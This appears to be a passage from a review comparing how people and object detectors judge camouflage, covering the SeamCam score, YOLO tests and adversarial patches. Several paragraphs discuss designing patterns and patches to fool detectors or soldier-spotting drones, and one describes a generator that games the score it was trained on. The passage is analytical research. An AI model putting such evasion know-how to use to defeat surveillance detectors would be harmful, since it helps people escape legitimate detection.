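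The study provides more evidence about misses than about detections in the wrong place. In an initial test with a grey suit, YOLO drew no boxes on the background, even though the researchers accepted any box with a confidence of at least 0.0001. This is encouraging, but there were only two background photographs. People clicked more than 150 pixels from the man in only four of 1,536 trials with the pasted images. They could wait until they were sure before pressing the key, so they had little reason to mistake a bush for a man. The researchers excluded these four trials from the analysis, although such clicks are the human errors most similar to a detector drawing a box on the wrong object.

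### SeamCam and human judgement

Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues (2026), in *SeamCam*, tested a detector-based score on far more images. SeamCam rates how well an animal is hidden in a photograph, given the animal's name and a mask that marks its true outline:

1. The detector Grounding DINO looks for the named animal and proposes boxes, including some with a confidence as low as 0.10.
2. A second model, SAM-2, traces the object in each of the seven most confident boxes.
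3. The program tries every combination of these outlines, up to 127 in total, and finds the one with the highest IoU with the true mask.
4. The score is 1 minus that IoU, so a higher score means better camouflage.

A frog scores 0.1 if the best combination of outlines has an IoU of 0.9 with its true outline, and 1 if none of the outlines touches it.

To compare SeamCam with human judgement, the researchers asked 94 people to choose the better-camouflaged animal in pairs of photographs. They collected 2,390 comparisons, of which 2,290 were usable. SeamCam's scores matched the majority's choice in 78.82% of the usable comparisons, while guessing would match 50%. CamOT, an earlier score that compares the visual features of the animal with those of the background, matched 53.89%.

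Karimi Monsefi and colleagues chose SeamCam's settings using 100 of the same pairs, but this is too small a share to explain much of the advantage. Agreement stayed between 77.5% and 79.7% across all four combinations of detector and outlining model they tried. This supports the view that camouflage works on a wide range of observers. The animals evolved to hide from predators or prey, yet the ones that people found hard to see were usually hard for several detectors too.

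The SeamCam score is less informative about how much better one animal is hidden than another. If it measured camouflage as people see it, the gap between two scores should generally be larger when people agree more strongly about which animal is harder to see. The correlation between the size of the gap and the strength of agreement was only 0.011. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues take this as a sign that the score works equally well on clear and doubtful pairs, but it also means that a large gap gives no extra reason to expect people to agree with the ranking.

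SeamCam also ignores boxes on the wrong object, because it uses the true mask to choose the best outlines. Suppose Grounding DINO gives a leaf a confidence of 0.9 and the frog beside it 0.2, and both boxes pass the filters. SeamCam discards the leaf and keeps the frog, which gets a score near 0, meaning it is easy to see. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would report only the leaf. SeamCam measures how well an ideal observer could locate the animal from the detector's proposals, which may be close to what a patient person does but is not what a deployed detector does.

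An adversarial attack could cause the opposite error. If a patch on a zebra stopped Grounding DINO from proposing any boxes, SeamCam would give the zebra the maximum score of 1, even in plain view on a lawn. SeamCam's agreement with people on 78.82% of pairs was measured on photographs of natural camouflage, so it provides no evidence about images altered to fool the detector.

### Patterns for both people and machines

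A soldier may need to hide from both a sentry and a drone's detector. Van der Burg and colleagues say good camouflage should protect against different algorithms as well as people, but that the best pattern for deceiving one algorithm may not work on another. They suggest concentrating on detectors that an opponent could easily obtain and use, such as YOLOv4-tiny.

A designer can give an optimisation program two goals, to fool the detector and to make the pattern look like its surroundings, as Wang, He and colleagues did with their road posters. These goals can conflict, because the strong colours and contrasts that affect a detector most may also attract a driver's attention. Even if the program scores a poster as similar to the road, drivers may still notice it.

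Elsayed and colleagues also designed photographs to fool both people and neural networks. The networks were confidently wrong, while people who glimpsed the images for a few hundredths of a second made only slightly more errors than usual. Later tests with unlimited time found a small influence on people's choices but no sign that they mistook the object. These experiments involved naming an object in a digital image, so they don't show whether a printed pattern could hide a person from both people and networks.

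Some methods aim only for patterns that look natural. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues describe AdvCam, which produces natural-looking images that make recognition systems fail. But a natural-looking pattern isn't necessarily hard to see. A jacket printed with autumn leaves might raise no suspicion on a grey street, yet anyone looking for its wearer would find him at once. To show that a pattern hides someone from people, researchers need to measure search times or hit rates rather than rely on ratings of how natural it looks.

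Studies should also test people and detectors on the same photographs. If a pattern hides a soldier from people in 40% of photographs and from a detector in 60%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on whether they fail on the same ones. An opponent who uses people and detectors together misses the soldier only when both fail, and tests on separate sets of photographs can't show how often that happens.

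### When one observer can stand in for the other

Results from people and detectors are most useful for predicting each other when nobody has optimised the patterns against either. SeamCam's agreement with people and YOLO's correlation with conspicuity suggest that a detector can roughly sort ordinary camouflage into better and worse. An army with hundreds of candidate patterns could reasonably use a detector to discard the most visible ones, if it checked close and distant views separately.

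Optimising a pattern for a score makes the score less trustworthy. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues demonstrated this when they trained an image generator to paint backgrounds that hide an animal, using either CamOT or SeamCam to select the training examples:

| Score used in training | CamOT score | SeamCam score |
|---|---|---|
| CamOT | 0.435 | 0.300 |
| SeamCam | 0.414 | 0.381 |

Each generator did best on the score used to train it. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues conclude that the first generator had learned to exploit CamOT without producing equally good camouflage. A generator could exploit SeamCam too, so they also tested the second generator's images on DGNet, a separate network for finding camouflaged objects. DGNet's outlines had an average IoU of 0.52 with the animals, compared with 0.64 and 0.75 for images from two earlier generators. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't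 specific to SeamCam, but it doesn't show whether people would also find the animals harder to spot. Fennell and colleagues used a safer method and tested their final patterns on new people.

Camouflage and adversarial attacks are most alike when they are used to hide an object. Both exploit the features their observer relies on, and evolved or designed camouflage often makes an object harder for both people and detectors to find. But people and networks rely on only some of the same features, and people can usually still see the object when an attack fools a network.

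The evidence is weakest for substitution, where the observer responds to the wrong object. Masquerade shows that people and animals can make this mistake, but none of these comparisons recorded whether people and detectors chose the same wrong object in the same scene. A decoy that fools people could fail against a detector, and a patch that people dismiss as coloured noise could still lead a detector to report an object with high confidence. Measuring how often a decoy works on a particular observer therefore requires testing it on that observer.
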